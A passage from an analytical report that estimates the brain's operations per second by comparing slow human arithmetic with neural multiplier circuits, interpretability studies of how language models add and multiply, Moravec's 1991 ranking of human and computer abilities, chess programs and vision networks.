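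A faster circuit could have one unit for each of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, with each unit firing only when its pair appeared. These units would connect to 40 output units, ten for each of the four decimal digits of the answer. This circuit would take 10 to 20 milliseconds because it has two stages, but it would need 8,140 neurons. Neither of these two designs combines Moravec's hundreds of neurons with a time close to his milliseconds.

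The same design can be used to estimate how fast a fully rewired brain might calculate. Moravec's ten neurons per circuit would make only five adders, enough to add two numbers below 32. If a surgeon made 176-unit multipliers instead, 100 billion neurons would make about 570 million. If each worked like an assembly line and completed a product every 10 milliseconds, together they would complete about 6 × 10^10 two-digit products per second (own calculation).

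The energy supply could lower this considerably. If a third of the units fire for each product, a product takes about 60 spikes. Lennie estimates that the brain has enough energy for at most about one spike per neuron per second, or 10^11 in total, which allows fewer than two billion products per second. This limit is probably too strict, because a spike that reaches three connections should use less energy than one that reaches thousands. Still, a brain rewired for multiplication would be roughly comparable in speed to a personal computer, which performs ten billion operations per second.

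### Noise and precision

Unlike threshold units, real neurons make errors. If each of the multiplier's 176 units were wrong 1% of the time and any error made the answer wrong, the multiplier would be right only 17% of the time. For it to be right 98% of the time, each unit could be wrong only once in 10,000 times.

The usual remedy is to use several copies of each unit and take the majority output. With five copies, the result is wrong only if at least three fail at once, which happens about once in 100,000 times if failures are independent. The multiplier would then have 880 neurons and, if the majority were always computed correctly, would be right 99.8% of the time.

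Timing is another problem. A spike lasts about a millisecond, but some inputs to an adder arrive many stages before others, so a neuron that represents a 1 has to keep firing until the later inputs arrive. In the simulation of the brain's router, the stimulated neurons fire 40 times per second, or once every 25 milliseconds. If every stage had to wait that long, the 22 stages would take more than half a second.

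Groups of neurons can avoid the wait, because some member of the group will nearly always have fired in the last millisecond. The smallest groups in that simulation had 80 neurons. A multiplier with 80 neurons for every unit would have about 14,000 neurons, only one in seven million of the brain's neurons (own calculation). So noise makes the circuit larger than Moravec suggested, but it can't be the main reason people calculate slowly.

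Noise matters more for the operations that the brain already performs. Telling 3,196 from 3,197 takes nearly 12 bits of precision. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough to represent the effect of a spike at a synapse. At 8-bit precision, a quantity near 3,196 is uncertain by about 12 (own calculation). That is good enough to judge which of two trees has more fruit, but useless for carrying a digit. Moravec points out that a single missed digit can spoil a whole calculation, whereas a gatherer can drop a berry without serious consequences.

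Exact arithmetic therefore requires splitting every number into digits and keeping each digit reliable, which takes many imprecise operations for each precise one. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. Multiplying two of these with the threshold design takes about 5,000 synaptic operations, not counting the exponents (own calculation).

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs to imitate one spike at one synapse, but imitating one FLOP takes roughly 5,000 spikes at synapses. If 10^15 spikes reach the brain's synapses each second and an engineer could use them all for multiplication, the brain would reach about 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

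### Dividing the gap into factors

With the multiplier, we can fill in more of the bookkeeping equation from the start of the report, E × (1/f) × W = 2 × 10^15. If the estimate of 10^15 is correct, E is 1. We can split W, the operations spent on each elementary step, into the number that a purpose-built circuit would need, the extra time that a person takes, and a remainder. All the values are this report's own calculations.

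| Factor | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the brain not working on the sum (1/f) | 20 | The 5% rise in energy use assumed earlier |
| Operations needed per elementary step | 72 | 504 operations for seven steps |
| Extra time | 100 | 14 seconds against about 0.14 |
| Representation and control | 1.4 × 10^10 | The remainder |
| Product | 2 × 10^15 | |

The last factor is by far the largest, and no experiment has measured it. Its size also depends on the others. It falls to about 3 × 10^8 if only a thousandth of the brain works on the sum, and to about 3 × 10^6 if the brain's true rate is also 10^13 operations per second. It is still large under any of these assumptions, and neither idleness nor slow neurons can account for it.

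Most of the remainder comes from the number of neurons. Five per cent of the brain is five billion neurons, 28 million times as many as in the multiplier. Each also receives, on average, about 500 times as many signals per second as a unit in the multiplier.

Some of the activity of these neurons represents the numbers. People see digits as complex shapes, as Scientific American notes, and recognising shapes takes many more than eight neurons per number. The digits then become words or mental pictures, which have their own associations.

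Another part of the slowness comes from control, because the brain has to choose each step from everything else it could do at that moment. Moravec thinks this is the main reason clerical work is hard. A clerk has to ignore the feel of the chair, the noise down the hall, family worries and even the texture of the paper. He thinks suppressing most of the mind's activity tires a clerk more than using the tiny part that does the sum.

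A better representation of numbers, such as the abacus, can help people calculate faster. Nordhaus describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo between a Japanese abacus champion and the US Army's most expert electric-calculator operator in Japan. Adding 50 numbers of three to six digits took the champion 75 seconds on average and the American 120. Nordhaus estimates that the champion had about four and a half times the computing power of a person calculating by hand, while people with the lowest grade of abacus licence were only about 10% faster than people calculating by hand.

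Gaining a factor of 4.5 from a tool as simple as an abacus is impressive, but it barely reduces a gap of 10^10, because the user still needs the same large networks to see each digit and choose each movement.

The factors in the table aren't fully separate. For example, the ten or so cycles a person may need for each elementary step are due to control but appear under time. The table therefore shows how much an explanation has to account for, but not how much each cause contributes.

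### Operations that nobody can reassign

The rewired brains suggest a better objection than slow arithmetic does. A processor rated at 10^15 FLOP/s can add and multiply any numbers a programmer chooses, but a synapse only applies its own weight to signals from one particular neuron and passes the result to another. Nobody can give it a different pair of numbers. On this view, simulating the brain would take 10^15 FLOP/s, but it is a mistake to say that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s.

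The second part of the objection concerns waste. Engineers can often remove many connections from an artificial neural network without changing its behavior much. If the same is true of the brain, a count of signals at synapses includes a lot of noise and duplication that contributes nothing to thought.

The usual reply is that people rate computers without asking whether the work is useful. A badly written program may leave a graphics processor multiplying zeros for most of the day without changing the processor's rating. On this argument, the waste is the software's fault. Graphics processors are also less flexible than their ratings imply. They can multiply far faster than their memory can supply numbers, so they reach full speed mainly on large tables of numbers, where each number is used in many multiplications. Unlike any processor, the brain can also grow new connections and change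 the strength of old ones.

The reply answers the complaint about waste better than the one about reassignment. The student can replace the bad program and the same processor will then do useful work at close to its rated speed, but a person can't replace the wiring of the visual cortex. Learning does redirect some of the brain's machinery, but slowly and within limits. Even Shukla's 25-fold advantage over an ordinary adult, though remarkable for a person, is negligible next to 10^15 operations per second.

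Carlsmith estimated how large a computer would be enough to do what the brain does. That estimate can ignore whether synapses could be reassigned to arithmetic, because the computer has to reproduce what they do, not what they might have done with other wiring. But how much arithmetic a brain could do depends on whether it is rewired. A rewired brain would compute 10^9 to 10^11 two-digit products per second, while the brain as it is computes about 0.07 per second, assuming 14 seconds per product.

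## Language models, whose operations can be counted

A language model, such as those behind the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. It is an artificial neural network that engineers train on huge amounts of writing. They don't build it as a calculator, but it can do sums, sometimes badly. Because it runs on a computer, anyone who knows its size can work out how many operations go into an answer. We can therefore use it to test the objection from slow sums, which is that poor calculation is evidence of a low operation count.

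### The cost of one answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. GPT-5 (2025) splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 3196 becomes 319 and 6, while Gemma 3 (2025) gives every digit its own token, as Bie, Dick and colleagues explain in *AI-rithmetic* (2026).

Most of a model's parameters are the weights on the connections between its units. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by an incoming signal and adds the result to a running total. These two operations give the usual rule of about two FLOPs per parameter per token. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which is small in a short text. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

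A language model that uses 10^11 parameters spends about 2 × 10^11 FLOPs on each token. If each digit and symbol is a token, "47 × 68 =" has six tokens. The computer runs the network once for each of them, and the sixth run produces the 3 of 3196. Three more runs produce the other digits, so the whole answer takes nine runs, or about 1.8 × 10^12 FLOPs. A processor gets the same answer with one multiply instruction. The table compares these with other ways to get the answer (own calculations).

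| How to calculate 47 × 68 | Operations |
|---|---|
| A processor | 1 multiply instruction |
| The 176-unit multiplier described earlier | 504 synaptic operations |
| A language model using 10^11 parameters | 1.8 × 10^12 FLOPs |
| A brain at 10^15 operations per second for 14 seconds | 1.4 × 10^16 operations |

The model uses about 2.6 × 10^11 FLOPs for each of the seven elementary steps. That is roughly eight thousand times less than the brain's supposed 2 × 10^15, but still far more than a single-digit product needs.

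The model is still fast. A processor that performs 10^14 FLOP/s would need only about 0.02 seconds for the 1.8 × 10^12 FLOPs (own calculation). Language models calculate poorly in that they use far too many operations and often get the answer wrong, whereas a person is usually right but slow.

### How models add

Modern language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. In each layer, a part called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a part made of artificial neurons processes the information at each token.

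*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 9. They mapped which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They tested such maps by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as expected.

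Researchers found two parallel paths in a language model for adding 36 and 59. One uses approximate values, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1, but nothing in the map resembled that. The model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but it had to develop its own method of adding.

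The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 made the model predict 1998.

These examples are selected successes, as the method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on short prompts, it captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needs a few hours to understand each map, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

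In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three older models add: GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and Llama 3.1-8B (2024). The models added every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. Internally, they represent each number as a position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix.

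Addition then works like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 lies six tenths of the way round and 59 lies nine tenths. Adding the two turns gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position shared by all numbers ending in 5. The circle that repeats every 100 gives the rough size. This looks much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the two teams used different methods on different models.

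To test the idea, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model the wrong first number, then replaced its internal activity with what the helix predicted for the right one. This restored much of the correct answer. They found that in GPT-J, attention in roughly layers 9 to 14 moves the two numbers to the last token, neurons in roughly layers 14 to 18 build the sum's position on the helix, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the neurons combine the two numbers' positions. They suspect that the circles reduce the effect of noise, just as people calculate more accurately with decimal digits than with a slide rule.

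Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different view of some of the same models. They studied two sizes of Llama 3 (2024), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four basic operations, and found that individual neurons act as simple rules of thumb. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the chance of every answer in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule picks out 158, but together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

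They sorted 91% of the most important neurons in Llama 3-8B into such rules. The model's accuracy was about 95%, and switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule applied to. When the model got a problem wrong, it usually had suitable rules, but they gave the right answer too little support.

The clock and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a rule of thumb, but we would also expect a neuron that reads one position on a circle to respond this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock could be one method among several. Neither account describes the model adding column by column and carrying, as children do at school.

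These experiments also give a better estimate of f, the fraction of operations that go to the sum, than brain scans can. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5%, were enough for arithmetic. If the same share held throughout a model using 10^11 parameters, about 3 × 10^9 of the 2 × 10^11 FLOPs per token would go to the sum (own calculation). The estimate is rough because the researchers left the early layers intact and held the other neurons at their average activity instead of removing them. On these figures, irrelevant work multiplies the FLOPs per token by about 70, and the remaining 3 × 10^9 are due to the network's inefficient way of doing the sum.

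### Why multiplication is harder to learn

Each digit of a sum depends mostly on one column, but a digit in the middle of a product depends on many pairs of digits. In 47 × 68, the tens digit depends on three of the four single-digit products. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the sixteen (own calculation).

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. It got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete answers. A 12-layer network did no better.

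They then trained a network of the original size on examples that at first included the written steps of the calculation. At each stage of training, they removed a few more tokens of these steps, until only the question and the answer were left. This network got all 1,000 test problems right without writing out any steps. Its first layer works out products of digit pairs and stores them at earlier tokens, and its second layer collects the products needed for each digit of the answer.

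Bai and colleagues trained a third network without the written steps, but added a training signal that rewarded it for tracking the running sum in each column. It reached 99% accuracy. They conclude that ordinary training gets stuck because it doesn't lead the network to connect digits that are far apart.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this diagnosis. It points out that each step of school multiplication needs only two digits and a carry, and argues that the distant connections come from the way the network lays out the calculation, not from multiplication itself. That seems right about the school method, but it doesn't conflict with the experiment, because a network that has to give each digit of the answer directly, with no room for intermediate steps, still has to combine many products at once.

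### Accuracy by number of digits

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026), the newest test of direct answers, gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems and allowed at most ten tokens for each answer, which leaves almost no room for written steps. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of the two-digit products right, 18% when one number had three digits, 2.6% when both did, and 0.8% for three digits times four. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% right on problems with up to two digits per number and 26.5% when both had three.

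The wrong answers were often close. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random errors. This fits the idea that models represent a number's parity separately from its exact value. But Gemma and Llama 3.2-3B didn't show the pattern, so it may be specific to the Qwen models.

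Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same multiplication problems as digits, words, images and sound. The models could read the numbers accurately in each form but still failed to multiply longer ones exactly, so misreading isn't the main problem.

Leading commercial models do much better. *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) reported that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits and every model failed at 15. An informal check, *LLM Mental Math*, asked models for seven products five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

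A perfect score on seven problems is only modest evidence, especially because the digits mostly run in order and such numbers may have appeared in the training data. Commercial models may also work through a problem in text before they answer, and Bai and colleagues note that some may use a calculator without showing it. High scores therefore don't show that the network can multiply large numbers directly.

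Written steps help only if the model gets each one right, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which a model with about 10.6 million parameters learned to split a multiplication into simple products and write them down. For 983 × 43, the model correctly worked out 900 × 40 = 36,000, but its final answer was 43,992 instead of 42,269. It could add two numbers almost perfectly, but the format required it to add as many as nine at once, and it got none of the multi-digit products completely right. The steps would probably have helped more if the model had kept a running total, as people do.

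The best evidence on models with a calculator comes from addition. In February 2026, Bie and colleagues published a test of seven systems, all from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each system to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Most of the models already made noticeable errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code. It usually wrote a short program to do the addition, and its few errors came from not using the program or from miscopying the result.

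When models added without using code, their common mistakes were misaligning the two numbers and getting a carry wrong in a column that summed to 9 or 10. About a fifth of all columns sum to 9 or 10, and in several models these carry errors were almost independent of one another. A model that gets 2% of such columns wrong adds 20-digit numbers correctly about 92% of the time, but 100-digit numbers only 67% of the time (own calculation). GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its tokens then all have the same length. People don't read numbers in tokens, so this doesn't affect them.

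### From models to brains

A system can therefore execute a known, large number of operations and still calculate poorly. The clearest evidence comes from Bai and colleagues' two small networks, one trained in the ordinary way and one first trained with written steps. The networks were the same size and received the same questions in the same format, so the computer performed the same number of operations for each answer. The network with ordinary training was right less than 1% of the time, while the other was right every time. An estimate of the number of operations based on accuracy would have been badly wrong for at least one of them.

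Qwen3.5-2B has about two and a half times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-0.8B, so it uses about two and a half times as many FLOPs per token. Yet Bolton and colleagues found that the larger model got fewer products right overall, 56.4% compared with 60.8%.

So poor calculation doesn't disprove a high operation count, in a model or in a brain. The argument also holds for models that calculate better, because a model that uses 10^11 parameters and never makes a mistake still performs 2 × 10^11 FLOPs for each token of the answer.

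The argument's weak point is the hardware. A language model runs on a processor that does exact arithmetic, and an engineer can stop the model and use the same processor as a very fast calculator. If a machine's power is what people can get it to compute, that measure includes the processor's FLOPs but not the brain's operations.

The comparison with the brain is weaker if the machine is taken to be the processor, whose multiplications can be reassigned to other tasks. But a user who can only type questions into a language model can't reassign them, just as a person can't reassign synapses. For that user, the machine is the network with its fixed weights, which performs 2 × 10^11 FLOPs per token whether or not it can multiply. Exact hardware even strengthens the argument in one respect, because language models make mistakes although nearly every underlying operation is exact to several digits,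 while the brain has to get exact answers from noisy parts.

Training on text matters less, because the argument requires only one system with a high operation count and poor arithmetic, whatever the cause. A language model learns to predict writing, most of which has nothing to do with arithmetic, while a child practises the multiplication table with a teacher who corrects mistakes. This difference may explain why a model calculates poorly, and the explanation may not apply to people.

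Language models also differ from people in memory. People soon lose intermediate results, whereas a model can look back at every token of a short text, including any results it has written down. However, a model can't take longer over a difficult token, as a person can over a difficult step, because it has a fixed number of layers and uses the same number of FLOPs on an easy digit as on a hard one. This difference makes language models a poor guide to why people are slow, but it doesn't affect whether a high operation count and poor calculation can go together.

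The difference in speed is a bigger problem, because the objection is about slowness and language models are fast. They show that a network can waste about 10^11 operations on an elementary step, but not that it can waste 10^15 or that the waste has to take two seconds. The brain's much larger operation count still needs its own explanation.

Comparing the brain with language models also can't confirm the figure of 10^15. If the brain performed only 10^12 operations per second, it would use about eight times as many operations per elementary step as the model does (own calculation). That is a closer match than 10^15 gives, but it isn't evidence for the lower figure, because the match depends on the size of the model chosen for the example.

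## Whether calculation is an unfair test

Slow arithmetic can't disprove a high operation count, but it may still be evidence of how well the brain uses its operations. That depends on whether arithmetic is a fair way to judge a brain. Unlike seeing and moving, arithmetic is a recent invention that people learn late and that requires exact answers reached one step at a time.

Moravec roughly estimates that people invented bookkeeping and similar procedures within the last ten thousand years, while their social instincts developed over several million years and the abilities to see and move, on which everything else depends, over hundreds of millions. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations (own calculation), and for most of that time few people did sums, so natural selection has had little chance to produce a circuit for long multiplication. Children also have years of practice at seeing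 before anyone shows them a multiplication table.

### A ranking from 1991

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, compared people with the average computer of the time. The computer was a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal to them at narrow reasoning such as playing chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

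His example for arithmetic is calculating π. Shanks spent years calculating 707 digits and got the last 180 wrong. In 1989, a new computer calculated more than a billion digits during a few months of testing.

The other end of the ranking reflects two decades of disappointment in robotics. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs already performed about as well and as fast as college freshmen. But the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed, and did much worse than a six-month-old child. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, while a robot that could find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

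Moravec attributes the pattern to evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became efficient at both. People underrate these skills because all people and most animals have them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thinks the parts of the brain that do it are poorly organised. People didn't notice how bad they were at it until they had computers to compare themselves with.

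Moravec's numbers are round, but they roughly fit his other estimates. In 1991 he thought that matching a brain would take 10^13 operations per second, a tenth of his later figure. A millionth of that is 10 million operations per second, which matches the 10 MIPS he gives for personal computers in 1993. If the same computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, the person managed ten operations per second. Only the best mental calculators are that fast, and by 1998 he had lowered the human rate to less than one operation per second. Still, the two ends of the ranking are a factor of 10^12 apart (own calculation), so an error of a factor of ten or a hundred hardly matters.

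The V100, a graphics processor in use by 2020, performs 10^14 FLOP/s, ten million times as many as the average computer of 1991. By Moravec's estimates, that is enough hardware to match people at perception, and it makes the computer's lead in arithmetic ten million times larger (own calculation).

### Why people are worse at sums than at chess

Recency can't be the whole explanation. Chess is younger than arithmetic, but in the ranking people are level with computers at chess and a million times behind at arithmetic. Reading is also recent, and by Zheng and Meister's measure it is several times faster than most of what people do.

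Stanislas Dehaene, one of the researchers behind the human Turing machine, has a theory that would explain the difference. He thinks children learn reading and arithmetic by reusing brain circuits that evolved for similar tasks, so how well they learn a skill depends on how well an old circuit fits it. The PET scans described earlier are consistent with this, since recalling 2 × 4 used a circuit that may be left over from counting on fingers.

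Moravec similarly thinks that people recognise written symbols the way their ancestors recognised berries and mushrooms, and learn to multiply the way their ancestors learned the village's procedures for cooking and making tents. Reading the digits in 47 × 68 is therefore easy, but following the procedure for multiplying them is harder, because a small mistake that would be harmless in cooking makes the answer wrong.

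Some parts of arithmetic do suit older abilities. Moravec says that in long division people guess each digit of the answer with a sense of proportion that their ancestors perhaps used to share out food. To divide 3,196 by 68, a person sees that 68 goes into 319 about four times, subtracts 272, and sees that it goes into the remaining 476 about seven times. A mechanical calculator can't guess, so it subtracts 68 four times from 319 and seven times from 476. Two good guesses replace eleven subtractions (own calculation), though the person still has to multiply 68 by each guessed digit to check it. Geometry depends even more on such abilities, because people can often see that two shapes match before they look for a proof.

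The objection that exact arithmetic is an unfair test of a brain has some merit. People would probably rank much higher if arithmetic were mostly estimation, but at exact addition, a few cogwheels in the calculator that Blaise Pascal designed in the 17th century are better and faster than a person.

### Arithmetic as one task among many

Carlsmith also thinks arithmetic is a poor guide to what the brain can compute. He writes that the brain "was not optimized to multiply large numbers or play board games", and that recognising objects, such as predators and food, seems a better test. He doubts that the effort a brain puts into tic-tac-toe, checkers, chess or Go has any simple relation to the FLOP/s a computer needs to play equally well.

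But his estimate covers every cognitive task a person can do, so it's hard to exclude calculation for being unnatural. His own examples include tasks that people didn't evolve to do either, such as taking up to a week to review a paper submitted to the journal Nature as well as an average reviewer would, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, within six hours.

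Including arithmetic still doesn't lower the estimate, because the estimate has to cover the most demanding task. Suppose a brain could do only three things, and the most efficient possible programs for them needed 1, 10^10 and 10^14 FLOP/s. A computer that did them one at a time would need 10^14 FLOP/s, and would still need that many if the first task took no computing. If the figure of 10^15 is right, a brain uses about 10^16 operations on a multiplication for which one is enough. That would affect the estimate only if the brain were similarly inefficient at everything, including the tasks that take the most computing.

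Some evidence of waste has nothing to do with arithmetic. One study that Carlsmith cites suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. Markus Meister told him that many neurons often carry the same information, presumably because a single neuron would be too unreliable. Computers don't have this problem, so ten numbers might replace thousands of neurons, in vision as much as in arithmetic. Carlsmith says that with more time he would have investigated this first, because it could mean the true requirement is much smaller than his estimates.

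On the other hand, brains use a lot of energy, and he would be surprised if evolution had kept large parts that do nothing necessary. This is stronger evidence that those parts are used than that they are efficient. Every part of a brain could be necessary and still work inefficiently, because evolution had to use slow and unreliable cells, fit them into a skull, run them on about 20 watts and modify old designs instead of starting again.

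### Chess

Chess is in the middle of the ranking, and Moravec used it to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. When Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS he estimates for a brain. If the two players were about equally strong, Kasparov was using his brain for chess at about one thirtieth efficiency. Moravec finds this plausible for Kasparov, though for hardly anyone else, and thinks it supports his estimate, which he based on the retina.

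Deep Blue's match with Kasparov is weak support for Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, because nobody has independently measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. If Deep Blue had needed only a three-thousandth of the brain's estimated power, Moravec could have called that plausible too. A machine that needed more than 100 million MIPS would have been harder to reconcile with his estimate, but he could have blamed an inefficient program.

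Kasparov's calculated efficiency also depends on how good Deep Blue's program was. Computer chess ratings rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, which Moravec attributes to a handful of good ideas and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Programmers have since found better ways to choose and judge moves, and programs stronger than any human player now run on phones. If such a program needs 10,000 MIPS, Kasparov's efficiency drops from a thirtieth to a ten-thousandth, even though his play in 1997 is the same. At 1,000 MIPS, it would be a hundred-thousandth (own calculation, with assumed figures for the program).

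Deep Blue's special chips make the comparison even harder to interpret. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), systems architect Dan Clemmensen guessed that one of Deep Blue's 256 position evaluators would fit on a $20 programmable chip. Moravec's rating implies that each evaluator did the work of about 12,000 MIPS (own calculation), at a time when a personal computer provided little more than 100. If Clemmensen was right, small purpose-built circuits can judge chess positions very cheaply, just as they can multiply numbers.

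The method gives odd results for ordinary players. In 1991 Moravec rated the average computer, with about 10 million operations per second, level with people at chess. If he meant ordinary players, their efficiency is one in ten million, and Kasparov was about 300,000 times as efficient (own calculation). The gap is this large because chess strength grows slowly with computing power. From 1956 to 1997, programs gained only about 270 rating points for each tenfold increase in the number of sequences they explored (own calculation), and some of that gain came from better ideas. A player who is somewhat better at choosing which moves to think about can therefore look far more efficient.

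### Vision

Vision should suit the brain much better than calculation. Carlsmith compares the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that labels photographs. The network chooses from 1,000 labels, and its five best guesses include the right one about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person's do. It uses about 10^9 FLOPs for each photograph. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so a computer running the network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed.

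The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 billion neurons, or 1–10% of the brain's total. If the brain's 10^15 operations per second are divided equally among its neurons, the visual cortex performs 10^13 to 10^14, or 1,000 to 10,000 times what the network uses. For the primary visual cortex, which handles the early stages of vision, the ratio is about 300 to 3,000 (own calculation). On these figures the brain is wasteful at vision too, but by a factor of thousands, compared with 10^16 for calculation.

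The network seems to do part of the same job. In one study of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex, a model based on a similar network explained 51.6% of the variation in firing that the picture could account for, more than any earlier model had.

But the visual cortex does many other things at the same time. In mice, its neurons also respond to the animal's own movements and to where the animal thinks it is in a maze. In the monkey study, the picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the 307 recorded neurons. The visual cortex also fills in missing parts of a moving pattern and keeps learning, whereas a typical network's weights stay fixed after training. The vision researcher Kate Storrs told Carlsmith that naming the main object in a picture is a tiny portion of what the visual system can do. It also lets people understand the world as a three-dimensional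 space they can move through.

The networks of the time also had trouble with labelling itself. On ObjectNet, a test set of real-world photographs, their performance fell by 40–45%, although a later network got 80% right within five guesses. Small changes to a picture could make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. People also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, perhaps 30,000 by one generous estimate, as well as about 5,000 faces. In one experiment with pictures shown for a fifth of a second, networks did better than people on ordinary pictures, but people generally did better on altered ones. These results date from 2020 or earlier, and newer networks have probably closed some of the gaps.

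Carlsmith tried to allow for both problems. He multiplied the network's operations per second by 10, 100 or 1,000 to estimate what it would need at human level, and took 1% of the visual cortex's capacity as a middle guess for the part used in labelling. He admits that he more or less made up the largest multiplier. On that middle guess, the brain uses 10^11 to 10^12 operations per second for labelling, and the network uses 10^10 to 10^13. The brain could then be anywhere from 100 times less efficient than the network to 100 times more efficient (own calculation).

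Finding objects in a picture takes more computation than naming them. EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates each object, uses about 300 times as many FLOPs per picture as EfficientNet-B2. At ten pictures a second, it would need 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, between a thirtieth and a third of the visual cortex's whole share (own calculation). So the brain is far less wasteful at vision than at arithmetic.

### The cheapest known programs

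The table below adds other tasks. Two of the programs come from Eric Drexler's 2019 comparison. Deep Speech 2 transcribes English and Mandarin about as accurately as people do, and Google's 2016 translation system reportedly came close to human quality. The program for locating sounds is the one by Lloyd Watts that Kurzweil used.

In the table, one instruction or calculation counts as one FLOP. The shares of the brain are guesses by Drexler, Kurzweil and Carlsmith, except for the 5% for arithmetic, which is the earlier assumption based on energy use. The ratios are this report's own calculations.

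| Task and program | Operations per second needed | 10^15 divided by this | Share of the brain | Ratio for that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 × 68 in 14 seconds, any calculator | 0.07 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 5% | 7 × 10^14 |
| Transcribing speech, Deep Speech 2 | 10^9 | 10^6 | 0.1% or more | 1,000 or more |
| Labelling ten pictures a second, EfficientNet-B2 | 10^10 | 10^5 | 1–10% | 1,000–10,000 |
| Translating a sentence a second, Google's system | 10^11 | 10^4 | 1% | 100 |
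| Locating sounds, Watts's program | 10^11 | 10^4 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Champion chess, Deep Blue | 3 × 10^12 | 330 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Champion chess, phone program (assumed) | 10^10 | 10^5 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Everything a person can do, no agreed program | Unknown | Unknown | 100% | Unknown |

Comparing a task with the whole brain's capacity makes every task look wasteful, because a single task uses only part of the brain. When only the relevant part is counted, the ratios for perception and language range from 10 to about 10,000. The ratio for arithmetic is more than ten orders of magnitude higher.

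However, the table can only include tasks for which a program about as good as a person already exists, and programmers tend to solve tasks that need little computation first. In 1991, when the average computer performed about 10 million operations per second, a similar table would have had entries for arithmetic, chess and theorem proving, but none for recognising pictures. A reader might have concluded that the brain was inefficient at everything. The tasks missing today may include those the brain does most efficiently.

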